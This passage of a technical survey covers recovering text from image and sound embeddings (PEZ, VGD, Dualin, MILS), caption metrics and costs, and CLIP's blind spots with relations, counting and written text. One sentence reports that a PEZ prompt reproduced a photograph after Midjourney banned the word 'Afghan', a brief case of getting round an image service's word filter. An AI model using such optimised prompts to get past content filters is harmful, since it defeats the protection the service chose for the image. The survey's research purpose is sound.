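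According to *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025), most methods of this kind add noise in training. Newer ones train on pictures that an image generator makes from the captions.

### Gradient search over tokens

The methods described so far all use a language model to keep the text fluent. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) searches for tokens directly, without one, by following gradients through CLIP's text encoder. Its algorithm, PEZ, looks for a prompt that will make an image generator such as Stable Diffusion produce something like a given picture.

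The text encoder receives each token in its vocabulary as a distinct vector. PEZ starts with a fixed number of positions, typically eight, and an adjustable vector at each. At every step, it finds the real token nearest to each adjustable vector and computes how small changes to those tokens' vectors would affect the cosine similarity with the image. It then moves the adjustable vectors in the direction that would increase the similarity. A single move is usually too small to reach another token, so if PEZ returned to the nearest tokens after each step, it could stay at the same ones forever. Instead, the adjustable vectors accumulate small moves over 3,000 steps. At the end, PEZ outputs the tokens nearest to them.

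The resulting prompts work well for their length. The pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from eight-token prompts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.674 to the MSCOCO originals. CLIP Interrogator, which combines a captioning model with a large bank of keywords, reached 0.690 with about 77 tokens.

The prompts mix real words, emojis and gibberish, as we should expect, since the objective doesn't reward readability. A prompt for a night scene contained "milkyway" and "campfire", its main elements, but one for an art style began "npr anime novels pureibanganesha". The text can even obscure its subject. When the image service Midjourney banned the word "Afghan" to protect a famous photograph, PEZ produced a prompt without that word that still reproduced the photograph.

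Longer prompts always matched CLIP's embedding of the target image more closely, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated pictures didn't become more similar to the target. Wen and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the encoder.

### Visually Guided Decoding

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, address the same task as PEZ but bring back the language model and do without gradients. They begin with an argument about why prompts such as PEZ's are unreadable. For a picture $I$ and a text $x$, Bayes' theorem gives

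$$P(I\mid x)=\frac{P(I)\,P(x\mid I)}{P(x)}$$

$P(I)$ is the same for every text, so a search for the prompt most likely to produce the picture favours unusual texts, which have a low $P(x)$. This argument is correct, but a text can also have a low $P(x)$ because it uses a specific word, such as "terrier" instead of "dog". The search doesn't reward fluency, which seems enough to explain the gibberish.

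Their method, VGD, adds such a reward:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x\;P_{\text{CLIP}}(I\mid x)\;P_{\text{LM}}(x)^{\alpha}$$

The first factor is CLIP's estimate of how likely the picture is given the text. It replaces the image generator's own probability, which would take far too long to compute for every candidate. The second factor is the language model's probability of the text, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets its weight. At $\alpha=0$, only the first factor counts. Kim and colleagues use $\alpha=0.67$.

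This is a noisy-channel objective, which engineers have long used in speech recognition and machine translation. A speech recogniser looks for a sentence that is plausible in itself and would plausibly have produced the recorded sound. VGD does the same with an image instead of a sound.

VGD builds the text with beam search. It starts with the word in CLIP's vocabulary that best matches the image. It then extends each of the 10 partial texts with the language model's 10 most probable next tokens and keeps the 10 highest-scoring of the 100 results. It stops when no extension improves the score or the text reaches its maximum length.

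#### One step with numbers

Suppose the target is again the photo of a dog on wet sand, and the beam holds only two partial texts, "dog running" and "dog beach". Each gets two possible next tokens. If we set CLIP's scale to 100 and treat the denominator of its softmax as equal for all candidates, the logarithm of the objective is, up to a constant,

$$100\cos(g(x),e)+\alpha\ln P_{\text{LM}}(x)$$

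With invented similarities and probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Candidate | Cosine similarity | $P_{\text{LM}}$ | Score at α = 0.67 | Score at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog running on | 0.24 | 0.006 | **20.6** | 23.5 |
| dog running along | 0.25 | 0.002 | **20.8** | 24.4 |
| dog beach sand | 0.27 | 0.00002 | 19.8 | **25.9** |
| dog beach scene | 0.26 | 0.00005 | 19.4 | **25.0** |

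For "dog running on", the score at α = 0.67 is 24 + 0.67 × (−5.12), or 20.6. Bold marks the two candidates that stay in the beam. The search continues with the beginnings of a normal sentence at α = 0.67, but with a list of keywords at 0.1. At 0.1, VGD can no longer produce any sentence that starts with "dog running", because it can't return to candidates it has dropped. MILS could still rewrite the keyword list in a later round.

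The same formula determines when VGD stops. At α = 0.67, adding a token with a probability of 0.1 lowers the score by about 1.5, so the token has to raise the cosine similarity by at least 0.015. Naming a small background object may not raise it that much. Kim and colleagues report that VGD sometimes misses local and background details in pictures with many objects, though they attribute this mainly to CLIP's image encoder representing mostly the main objects.

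#### Results

Kim and colleagues tested the methods on 100 pictures from each of four collections. They gave each method's prompts to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used a larger CLIP model to measure how similar the generated picture was to the target. On MSCOCO, as prompts grew from 16 to 64 tokens, PEZ's similarity score fell from 0.687 to 0.670, while VGD's rose from 0.650 to 0.678. VGD scored lower than PEZ on all four collections at 16 and 32 tokens, but higher on three of them at 64.

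A variant that uses LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, did better, scoring 0.724 on MSCOCO. Kim and colleagues describe its results as the best on all four collections, but on Celeb-A, a set of celebrity portraits, it scored 0.546 and PEZ scored 0.622. Because LLaVA receives the picture itself, the variant's results are weak evidence of what one can recover from an embedding.

VGD's advantage in readability is much clearer. On MSCOCO, its prompts had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) of 89, compared with 767 for PEZ. VGD also took 15 seconds per prompt, while PEZ took 193. When people compared pictures from five methods, 60.5% chose VGD's as the most similar to the target.

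An ablation on Lexica.art, a collection of AI-generated art, shows what each factor in the objective contributes. BERTScore, in the last column, measures how close a prompt's meaning is to that of the original.

| Version | Similarity of generated picture | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and language model | 0.735 | 0.801 |
| CLIP only | 0.768 | 0.751 |
| Language model only | 0.487 | 0.791 |

Dropping the language model gave the closest pictures and the least coherent text, so in this test, more readable text meant slightly less similar pictures. The last row is a reason for caution about BERTScore, because the language model on its own doesn't use the picture, yet its text scores almost as well as VGD's.

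#### Mismatched encoders

VGD's scorer is a CLIP model with the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1. Kim and colleagues tried two other CLIP models as the scorer with the same image generator. Similarity fell from 0.735 to 0.655 with one and to 0.626 with the other, the larger of the two. They conclude that CLIP is a good substitute for the generator's own probability only when the encoders match.

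A second possible reason is that the original scorer and the model that measured the final similarity both learned from LAION-2B images, so they may emphasise the same details. If either explanation is right, a readable text that fits one encoder's embedding well may fit another's less well. Changing the language model had much less effect. With 32 tokens on MSCOCO, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.656 and 0.670.

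### What readable prompts leave out

In *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that readable prompts from gradient-free methods still miss fine visual detail. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits the prompt. The noise strongly influences the layout, so one prompt can produce many different pictures. Their method, Dualin, recovers both a prompt and the noise. A vision-language model describes the picture, CLIP selects keywords for its style, a language model writes candidate prompts from the description and keywords, and CLIP picks the best one. Dualin then runs the diffusion model backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise.

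On MSCOCO with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generated pictures had a similarity to the target of 0.906 for Dualin, 0.804 for VGD and 0.725 for PEZ. VGD scored well below Dualin, which optimizes the prompt and noise together, but above PEZ, which uses gradient search. The comparison with gradient search differs from Kim and colleagues' results at 16 and 32 tokens, and the two tests used different image generators.

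On DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts for image generators, Dualin's prompts matched the target's CLIP embedding much better than VGD's did, with a cosine similarity of 0.353 instead of 0.297. But without the recovered noise, Dualin's pictures were no closer to the target, scoring 0.807 to VGD's 0.806. So a text can fit an embedding better without reproducing the picture better. Adding the noise raised Dualin's score to 0.928. Liu and colleagues need the picture itself to recover the noise, so this improvement isn't available to someone who has only the embedding.

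### The methods compared

The table compares these methods with MILS's whole-sentence search. "Training" means training for this task, beyond that of the ready-made models.

| Method | Unit proposed | Feedback used | Access needed | Training | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILS | whole caption | similarity of each caption | similarity scores | none | fluent |
| ZeroCap | next token | similarity of each partial sentence | similarity scores; inside of the language model | none | fluent, with frequent confabulation |
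| MeaCap | concepts, then single words | similarity to the image and to retrieved captions | similarity scores; caption memory; word probabilities | none in the basic version | fluent and plain |
| DeCap | next token | none while writing | similarity scores and embeddings for the caption memory | decoder, on text | fluent, in the style of its training text |
| CapDec | next token | none while writing | the image embedding itself | decoder, on text | fluent, in the style of its training text |
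| PEZ | all tokens at once | gradient of the similarity | inside of the text encoder | none | words mixed with gibberish |
| VGD | next token | similarity and text probability | similarity scores; token probabilities | none | mostly fluent |
| Dualin | whole prompt | similarity of each prompt | the picture; inside of the image generator for the noise | none | fluent and detailed |

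## How good the recovered text is for images, video and audio

Ashutosh and colleagues test MILS by comparing its sentences with ones that people wrote for the same image, video or sound. Captioning researchers mostly rely on a few automatic metrics for such comparisons:

- BLEU is the share of a caption's words and short word sequences that also occur in the human captions. The usual version, BLEU-4, combines the shares for sequences of one to four words.
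- METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same root, and takes their order into account.
- CIDEr also compares short word sequences, but gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset as a whole.
- SPICE breaks captions down into objects, attributes and relations, and measures how many of these they share.

Higher is better for all four, and researchers usually multiply the scores by 100. CIDEr can exceed 100.

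### Why agreement with human captions is indirect evidence

None of these metrics uses the photo or its embedding. For a photo of a surfer, MILS wrote "Individual in a wetsuit on the shore with a board". If a person had written "a man in a wetsuit holding a surfboard on the beach", only six of MILS's ten words would match, and none of its four-word sequences would. The caption "a man in a wetsuit holding a guitar on the beach" would match on ten of its eleven words and half of its four-word sequences, although there is no guitar in the photo. SPICE handles this case better because it compares objects, but it also lowers the score when a caption names an object that is in the photo but that no annotator mentioned.

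A high automatic score doesn't guarantee that people will like a caption. The captioning system in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014) scored 29.1 on BLEU-4 on MSCOCO, compared with 21.7 for captions written by people, but human judges rated its captions as equal to or better than the human ones only 34% of the time.

Scores also depend heavily on which sentences a method has available. Zeng and colleagues tested a baseline that returns the closest caption in a memory. It had a CIDEr of 25.6 and a METEOR of 13.3 when the memory held web descriptions, and 53.4 and 20.4 when it held MSCOCO's own training captions. The photos' embeddings contained no more information the second time, so the gain came from having better sentences to choose from, in both content and style.

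For the recovered text to be faithful, the embedding must also support each claim. However, the metrics give full credit for correct details that the language model guessed, and none for details that the embedding contains but the annotators left out. A good average score is therefore evidence that a method often gets the main content right, but it doesn't show how much of that content came from the embedding.

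Researchers also disagree about which metrics matter most. Ashutosh and colleagues focus on METEOR and SPICE, because these take meaning into account and agree better with human preferences. They add that MILS never learns a benchmark's vocabulary, which puts it at a disadvantage on exact wording. Sammani and colleagues call CIDEr and SPICE the most critical metrics. The choice of metric affects the ranking, since their captions score higher than ZeroCap's on CIDEr and SPICE but lower on METEOR and BLEU-4.

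### MILS on three benchmarks

*Text-Only LLM Goes Multimodal*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives these METEOR scores:

| | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | MSCOCO, 5,000 images | MSR-VTT, 2,990 videos of 10 to 30 seconds | Clotho recordings |
| MILS | 15.0 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| Compared with | MeaCap, 14.1 | a trained video captioner, 11.3 | ZerAuCap, 9.4 |

The article's conclusion that MILS outperformed models with task-specific training holds only for the video comparison. ZerAuCap and the basic version of MeaCap aren't trained for captioning, and image captioners that are score far higher than MILS. For example, ClipCap, which is trained on MSCOCO, has a METEOR score of 27.5.

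#### Images

It is doubtful that MILS beats MeaCap. Zeng and colleagues report a METEOR score of 16.6 for MeaCap's basic version, not 14.1, which would put MILS 1.6 points behind instead of 0.9 ahead. We don't know why the figures differ, though a rerun of MeaCap with other settings could explain it. MeaCap does have the advantage of a memory of real captions, which MILS lacks. When that memory held MSCOCO's training captions, MeaCap reached 20.6, still without any training.

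#### Video

Another research group trained two versions of the video captioner, one on HowTo100M, a collection of narrated instructional videos, and one on VideoCC3M, whose clips carry captions transferred automatically from similar web images. Ashutosh and colleagues report that MILS beat the HowTo100M version on both METEOR and CIDEr, but beat the VideoCC3M version only on METEOR. They note that the difference between the two versions shows how much the training data matters.

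We can't learn much from these results about whether MILS can recover events from a video's embedding. ViCLIP uses eight frames per video, or roughly one every one to four seconds in this test set. A caption such as "a man is cooking" might match the human captions well even if the embedding contained no more information than a single frame.

#### Sound

Like MILS, ZerAuCap uses a pretrained audio-text model to guide a language model, but it also puts keywords for likely sounds into the prompt. MILS's METEOR score is about a third higher than ZerAuCap's, and Ashutosh and colleagues report particularly clear gains on METEOR and SPICE. These gains are surprising because ImageBind aligns sound with text only weakly.

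Some of the gain may come from the starting sentences. They already read like audio captions, so even a poorly chosen one would share some wording with the human captions. One could measure this by running MILS with the embedding of a different recording and scoring the result against the original captions.

Ashutosh and colleagues describe MILS as the new state of the art in "emergent zero-shot" captioning of images, video and audio, meaning captioning by systems that were never trained for that task. For audio, there are few systems to compare it with. HyperAI's ranking of published results, *Zero Shot Audio Captioning On Clotho*, lists only ZerAuCap.

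### A replication on MSCOCO

In April 2025, Benhammou and colleagues compared their rerun of MILS on 5,000 MSCOCO images with BLIP-2 and GPT-4V, two models that caption a picture in a single pass. BLIP-2 uses a small network to convert picture features into input for a language model. They asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model, for a one-sentence description. The table combines their results for these three systems with figures for other methods from Zeng and colleagues.

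| Method | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | 2.6 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| Closest web description | 4.6 | 13.3 | 25.6 |
| MILS | 7.8 | 15.0 | 32.3 |
| MeaCap, basic version | 7.1 | 16.6 | 42.5 |
| Closest MSCOCO training caption | 12.4 | 20.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4V | 17.5 | 27.3 | 59.2 |
| BLIP-2 | 27.2 | 46.6 | 85.7 |
| ClipCap, trained on MSCOCO | 33.5 | 27.5 | 113.1 |

The replication's METEOR score for MILS agrees with the published one. In the replication, MILS is far behind ordinary captioning models, with a CIDEr of 32.3 compared with BLIP-2's 85.7.

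BLIP-2's METEOR score of 46.6 is probably not comparable with the others. ClipCap clearly beats BLIP-2 on BLEU-4 and CIDEr but scores only 27.5 on METEOR, and the best of the trained captioners that Zeng and colleagues list scores 30.9. A different implementation of METEOR might explain the discrepancy, but that wouldn't affect the gap in CIDEr.

Part of that gap comes from style. Benhammou and colleagues considered GPT-4V's captions the most detailed and natural of the three, yet BLIP-2's plainer ones scored much higher on CIDEr. MILS is at a further disadvantage because its captions often sound like its starting phrases. For a picture of children playing soccer, it wrote "Photo capturing the intensity of a high-intensity soccer game", which few annotators would write. But the caption also leaves out the children, whom both other models mention.

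The third picture in their comparison shows a traffic light at night. GPT-4V described green arrows and blurred cars. MILS described the light and its dark urban surroundings but added "a bike turning", and Benhammou and colleagues point out that it invented the bike. One would expect this kind of confabulation from the search, because the arrows may well make the embedding support "turning", and a language model has to name something that turns. The score didn't eliminate the bike in ten iterations. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, and Benhammou and colleagues did not count such errors over the 5,000 captions.

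The comparison also doesn't measure how much information SigLIP's embedding lacks. BLIP-2 and GPT-4V receive the picture, while MILS's generator receives only scores based on one vector. MILS could do worse because the vector lacks a detail, the generator never proposed it, or the wording didn't match.

### What a caption costs

| | MILS | GPT-4V | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $291.66 | $5.41 | $0.65 |
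| Cost per image | $0.058 | $0.0011 | $0.00013 |
| Total time | 116 h 40 min | 6 h 48 min | 31 min 34 s |
| Time per image | 84 s | 4.9 s | 0.4 s |

By these figures, MILS takes about 450 times as long per image as BLIP-2 and 54 times as long as GPT-4V, though GPT-4V's time includes deliberate pauses between requests.

The 116 hours and 40 minutes that Benhammou and colleagues report for MILS are almost certainly total graphics processor (GPU) time, so eight GPUs working in parallel would need about 14 and a half hours. They list eight A100 GPUs next to the running time, which could mean that all eight ran for 116 hours, but the reported cost of $291.66 works out to $2.50 per hour. If that paid for eight GPUs, each would cost only 31 cents per hour, although the single, less powerful A10 that ran BLIP-2 on the same cloud service cost about $1.24. The published code is also consistent with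 total GPU time, since according to SourcePulse's *MILS by facebookresearch*, it runs on a single A100, with examples that divide the images among eight.

The starting set is the same for all images, so most of the 84 seconds probably goes to the ten rounds in which Llama writes new captions. Ashutosh and colleagues list the slow search as a limitation and expect faster language models to help.

At this rate, captioning a million images would cost about $58,000, which is hard to justify when BLIP-2 would do it for $130. The cost matters less to a researcher who wants to examine a few hundred embeddings, because that would cost less than $30.

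### The dispute over "without any training"

The title of the MILS paper says that language models can see and hear "without any training". Benhammou and colleagues object that MILS merely replaces training with a search that takes a lot of compute. This is a good argument against using MILS for captioning when compute is limited, but it doesn't contradict the title, because a slow method can still need no training.

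A stronger objection is that MILS moves the training requirement to a pretrained scorer, as The Decoder's *Meta's new MILS system teaches LLMs to handle multimedia data* notes. Without SigLIP, Llama would have no information about the picture, and SigLIP learned from a very large number of images paired with text, which is supervision by a strict standard. *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025) calls multimodal language models "inherently supervised" because they train on image-text pairs, even when they have not been trained for the specific captioning task under test.

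The MILS paper answers this objection by noting that its scorer, SigLIP, never learned to caption. SigLIP can only rate sentences it is given, and the web texts used to train such models are not the clean, curated captions that captioning models learn from. According to Ashutosh and colleagues, the combined system is new because it performs a task that neither part was trained for.

The reply is most convincing for sound, because ImageBind's training contained no descriptions of sounds. It is weakest for video, because ViCLIP trained on clips with machine-written captions. ViCLIP still can't write captions, but it has learned which ones fit which videos.

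The phrase "see and hear" also overstates what Llama does, since it receives only text and numbers. Ashutosh and colleagues write "without any additional training" in their summary for non-specialists. That wording is accurate and would have avoided most of the dispute.

The scorer's training is not a flaw for embedding inversion, because the scorer's embedding is the object of study. It matters more whether the generator has learned what typical answers look like. A decoder trained on MSCOCO captions can produce a plausible one from very little information. MILS does not train Llama this way, but Llama's general knowledge of which things occur together can have a similar effect.

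### Captioning without a search

Current multimodal models describe a picture in one pass, so there is little reason to use MILS for ordinary captioning. These models need not be large. *One Patch to Caption Them All* uses models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, including Qwen3 VL, as strong supervised baselines. *MM-SeR*, a 2026 paper on captioning for devices such as navigation robots, replaced the language model in a multimodal system with one of 125 million parameters. The result was 93 times smaller and performed comparably. The paper concludes that factual captioning needs little of a large language model's reasoning ability.

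Multimodal models need the picture, whereas MILS can search for a matching sentence with only a SigLIP embedding. Even when the picture is available, MILS is better suited to finding out what SigLIP's embedding contains, because a multimodal model would describe details that SigLIP may have discarded. Reading embeddings is therefore a more interesting use of MILS than captioning, but the caption benchmarks do not test it directly.

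### Cross-modal arithmetic

For cross-modal arithmetic, Ashutosh and colleagues use MILS to invert the embeddings of an image and a sound separately, and then a language model merges the two captions into a prompt for an image generator. The embeddings are never added together, which would be meaningless because SigLIP and ImageBind, the models that produced them, have different embedding spaces. Any information missing from the captions is lost before the merge. In the example of the crane on grass, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. The image embedding probably distinguishes them, but the caption does not, so the image generator may draw the wrong one.

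The later steps also add content, so the final picture is poor evidence of what either embedding contained. The crane ends up beside the shore, a relation found in neither caption. The prompt allows imaginative combinations that need not be true in the real world. MILS then rewrites the merged sentence to get a higher score from a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. Ashutosh and colleagues note that such rewriting adds aesthetic details.

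The only evidence for this application is a set of examples, which show that the pipeline can combine the main subjects of an image and a sound, but not how often it succeeds. By contrast, ZeroCap's arithmetic on the vectors themselves was tested on a benchmark with correct answers.

MILS could invert a real sum with only a small change. Let $a$ be the embedding of the image and $b$ that of the sound, both from ImageBind, and let $y$ be the embedding of a candidate caption. If all three have length 1, then

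$$\cos(y,\,a+b)=\frac{y\cdot a+y\cdot b}{\|a+b\|}$$

The denominator is the same for every caption, so the search would look for the caption with the highest total similarity to the image and the sound. That caption may not describe both. Suppose "a crane on grass" scores 0.30 with the image and 0.03 with the sound, while "a crane beside breaking waves" scores 0.20 and 0.12. The first caption has the higher total, 0.33 to 0.32, although it doesn't mention the sound. A test would need image and sound pairs with known content, and a count of how often the recovered sentence mentions both.

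## What the similarity score rewards and where it misleads the search

In the crane and waves example, the search works correctly but still returns a caption that omits the sound, because that caption scores highest. The same can happen with a single picture. When the scorer rates captions wrongly, a better search only finds the wrong text more reliably. Researchers usually look for such faults by giving an encoder a picture with one true and one false caption and checking which scores higher.

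### The modality gap

Even an excellent caption scores far below 1. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *L-CLIPScore*, put CLIP's raw cosine similarities between 0 and 0.4. One reason is the modality gap, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, first described. They embedded 5,000 pairs from MSCOCO with CLIP and found that the average image embedding and the average text embedding lie 0.82 apart, although all the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. That distance alone limits the scores. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, and the average squared distance within pairs can't be smaller than the squared distance between the two averages. The average similarity of matching pairs is therefore at most

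$$1-\frac{0.82^2}{2}\approx 0.66$$

Real scores are lower still, probably because a picture also differs from its caption in everything that the caption leaves out.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues observed that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights start with different cones, and contrastive training then keeps the cones apart.

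Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap between images and texts to the captions instead. A caption contains much less information than its picture, and the image encoder can't predict which details the caption will mention. This limits how similar matching pairs can become, so training lowers the loss further by pushing mismatched pairs apart, which also separates images from texts. To test this, they trained models on pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness. When the captions listed every attribute, training closed even a large initial gap. With real photos, the gap was larger when they cut captions to a half or a quarter of their length.

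*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports the opposite result. In its idealised simulation, a gap remained after training, which it attributes to the contrastive loss itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched training pairs and insufficient training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) says the gap still lacks a mechanistic explanation.

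A search can work despite the gap because it only compares captions of the same picture. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text averages in CLIP and SigLIP models. Let $\beta_x$ and $\beta_t$ be the coordinates of a picture $x$ and a caption $t$ along that direction, and let $x_\perp$ and $t_\perp$ be the remaining parts of the two vectors. If we write $\beta_t$ as the average for all texts, $\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}$, plus the caption's own deviation $r_t$, the score becomes

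$$x\cdot t=x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\beta_x\,\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}+\beta_x\,r_t$$

The middle term is the same for every caption of the picture, so it doesn't change how the captions rank. If $\beta_x$ is 0.4 and the text average is −0.4, the term lowers every score by 0.16.

The last term affects the ranking. A caption with an $r_t$ of 0.05 gains 0.02 because it lies slightly closer to the image side of the space, and it would gain about as much with most other pictures. The term still seems to carry some useful information. In a classification test, Sharma and Saxena removed the average image offset that produces most of this term, and 7.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong while 5.8% changed from wrong to right.

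### Word order and relations

Training batches rarely contain two captions with the same words in a different order. An encoder can therefore usually match the right caption by recognising the things a caption mentions, without representing how they relate. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour.

The classic test is Winoground, a set of hand-made examples from 2022. Each has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. The text score is the share of examples in which a model picks the right caption for both pictures, and the image score is the share in which it picks the right picture for both captions. The group score is the share in which it does both. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) compares many scorers on Winoground, including PAC-S++, which is built on CLIP. Two others, VQAScore and the paper's own BEiTScore, process the picture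 and caption together. VQAScore prompts a large model to judge whether the picture shows what the caption says.

| Scorer | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 30.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| PAC-S++ ViT-L | 31.5 | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| BEiTScore-L | 55.5 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| VQAScore | 60.8 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

CLIP's image score on Winoground is well below chance. We should expect this if the two captions have almost the same embedding, because CLIP then prefers the same picture for both and must be wrong about one of them. Winoground tests more than word order, though. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that models can also fail because the relevant object is small or out of focus.

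The scorers that do best need the picture each time they score a caption, so they can't replace SigLIP in a search that has only a stored embedding. The method in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) has the same limitation, because it matches parts of the caption to crops of the picture.

Recent work on encoders has reduced the problem but not solved it. In *BindCLIP* (September 2026), Song, Zhang and colleagues tested an unmodified CLIP on ARO, a benchmark of relations and attributes. It picked the caption with the right relation 53.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On What'sUp, which contains photographs of the same objects in different arrangements, it matched both arrangements correctly for only 4 of 410 pairs. Their own scorer, which uses the features of individual image patches, raised these results to 57.19% and 17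 pairs. Fine-tuning helps more. The model in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) improved on CLIP by 14.4% on ARO's relations and by 21.9% on its word-order test.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's image embeddings contain much of the information about which attributes belong to which object. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle, and asked CLIP to choose between the true caption and one with the colours or other attributes swapped. On three datasets, CLIP was right in 56%, 51% and 50% of cases. But linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings alone named the attribute of a given object correctly in 95% to 99% of cases, including for combinations that had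 not appeared in training. With many objects in the scene, their accuracy fell to about 60%, still well above chance.

So the image and text embeddings both record which colour belongs to which object, but they do so in different directions, and the cosine between them doesn't reflect it. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix $A$ to correct this and used the product of $x$ and $A\,t$ as the score. Accuracy on the three datasets rose to 95%, 97% and 94%. They also tested it on SugarCrepe, a benchmark that pairs true captions with fluent false ones. Accuracy on swapped captions there rose from 62% to 74% when they trained the matrix on MSCOCO, the source of SugarCrepe's pictures, and to 68% when they trained it on other web images.

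The matrix changes only the text embeddings, so a search could use it with existing image embeddings. However, it makes recognition of single objects slightly worse.

### Two captions with the same words

Suppose a photo shows a cat chasing a dog, and "a cat chases a dog" scores 0.301 while "a dog chases a cat" scores 0.300. At CLIP's scale of 100, the true caption gets a probability of 52.5% and the false one 47.5%.

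A search doesn't compare only these two sentences. It also tries "a cat running after a dog", "a dog in pursuit of a cat" and so on, and each wording shifts the score a little for reasons that have nothing to do with who is chasing whom. Suppose these shifts are random with a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times the difference that the relation makes. We can then calculate how often the highest-scoring caption has the relation right:

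| Wordings with the true relation | Wordings with the false relation | Highest score has the true relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53% |
| 25 | 25 | 56% |
| 5 | 45 | 12% |

Trying 50 captions instead of two barely helps. The last row assumes that the language model proposes dogs chasing cats nine times as often as the reverse, which is plausible because texts mention it more often. If the scores contained no information about the relation, the true relation would win 10% of the time, so the result is almost entirely due to the language prior. More rounds would probably make this worse, since the generator is given the leading captions and writes more like them.

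The search is less likely to choose a caption that names the wrong object. If the 45 false captions named a horse instead of a cat and lost 0.05 for it, one of the five true captions would win nearly every time. We should therefore trust the objects in a recovered caption much more than the relations between them. To find out whether a particular error came from the scorer or from the search, we also have to score the true caption.

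### Objects, numbers and negation

The results of Gomes and colleagues show how much the type of error matters. The table shows how often CLIP ViT-L scored the true caption above the false one, where guessing would give 50%. The first five rows come from SugarCrepe and the last two from VALSE, a similar benchmark.

| What is wrong in the false caption | CLIP picks the true caption |
|---|---|
| A different object | 96.2% |
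| A different attribute | 84.9% |
| A different relation | 70.8% |
| Two attributes swapped | 70.0% |
| Two objects swapped | 61.6% |
| A wrong number | 58.2% to 66.0%, depending on the test |
| Something present described as absent, or the reverse | 73.9% |

Schrodi and colleagues attribute both the preference for objects and the modality gap to an imbalance between pictures and captions. Captions nearly always name the main object in a photo but include only a few of its attributes. The image encoder has to produce a vector that matches a caption it isn't given, so it does best by giving most weight to what the caption is likely to include.

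The bias towards objects depends on how likely a caption is to mention an object when the picture shows it, rather than on how common object words are overall. Attribute words were more frequent than object words in the LAION-2B captions that Schrodi and colleagues counted. They confirmed that mentions in captions matter by training five models on their digit pictures, each with captions that always mentioned a different factor. Each model became biased towards its own factor, such as the digit, the colour or the thickness of the line.

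In a search, naming the main object therefore raises the score much more than naming a small object in the background, so a caption with a word limit loses its background details first.

Numbers and negation are difficult for related reasons. "Three dogs on a beach" and "four dogs on a beach" share nearly all their content, and web captions often omit the count. A caption with "no dog" still contains the word "dog", and people seldom write down what a photo doesn't show. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes counting as brittle and negation as unreliable in such models. Further training doesn't always help. The larger model of LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer captions, picked the right caption in only 42.8% of the presence-or-absence cases, which is worse than guessing.

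Negation matters little for MILS because its generator is unlikely to list what is missing, but numbers matter more. If a recovered caption mentions "three people", "people" is probably right, but "three" may come from the language model.

### Writing in the picture

Many web images contain words that their captions repeat, such as a product name on a package, so contrastive training rewards an encoder for recognizing written words. In 87.8% of cases in a test by Gomes and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L distinguished a caption that correctly quoted the writing in a photo from one that misquoted it.

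The drawback is that writing can outweigh what the picture otherwise shows. Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025), in *TikZero*, tested models that draw scientific figures from a caption, and used SigLIP to measure how well each figure fitted its caption. They then measured again with the text in the figures blanked out:

| Model | Score with text | Score without text |
|---|---|---|
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 |
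| IDEFICS 3 | 14.3 | 4.9 |
| TikZero, best version in this test | 10.6 | 8.2 |

The first two models seemed clearly better than TikZero only when the figures included text. Belouadi and colleagues attribute AutomaTikZ v2's advantage mainly to its copying text from the caption. Most photos contain much less writing than scientific figures, so the effect on photos is probably smaller on average, but it could be large for a picture of a shop front or a book cover. If a photo shows a plain cardboard box labelled "oranges", a search may well return a false caption about fruit because the word "oranges" matches the embedding.

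### Over-optimisation

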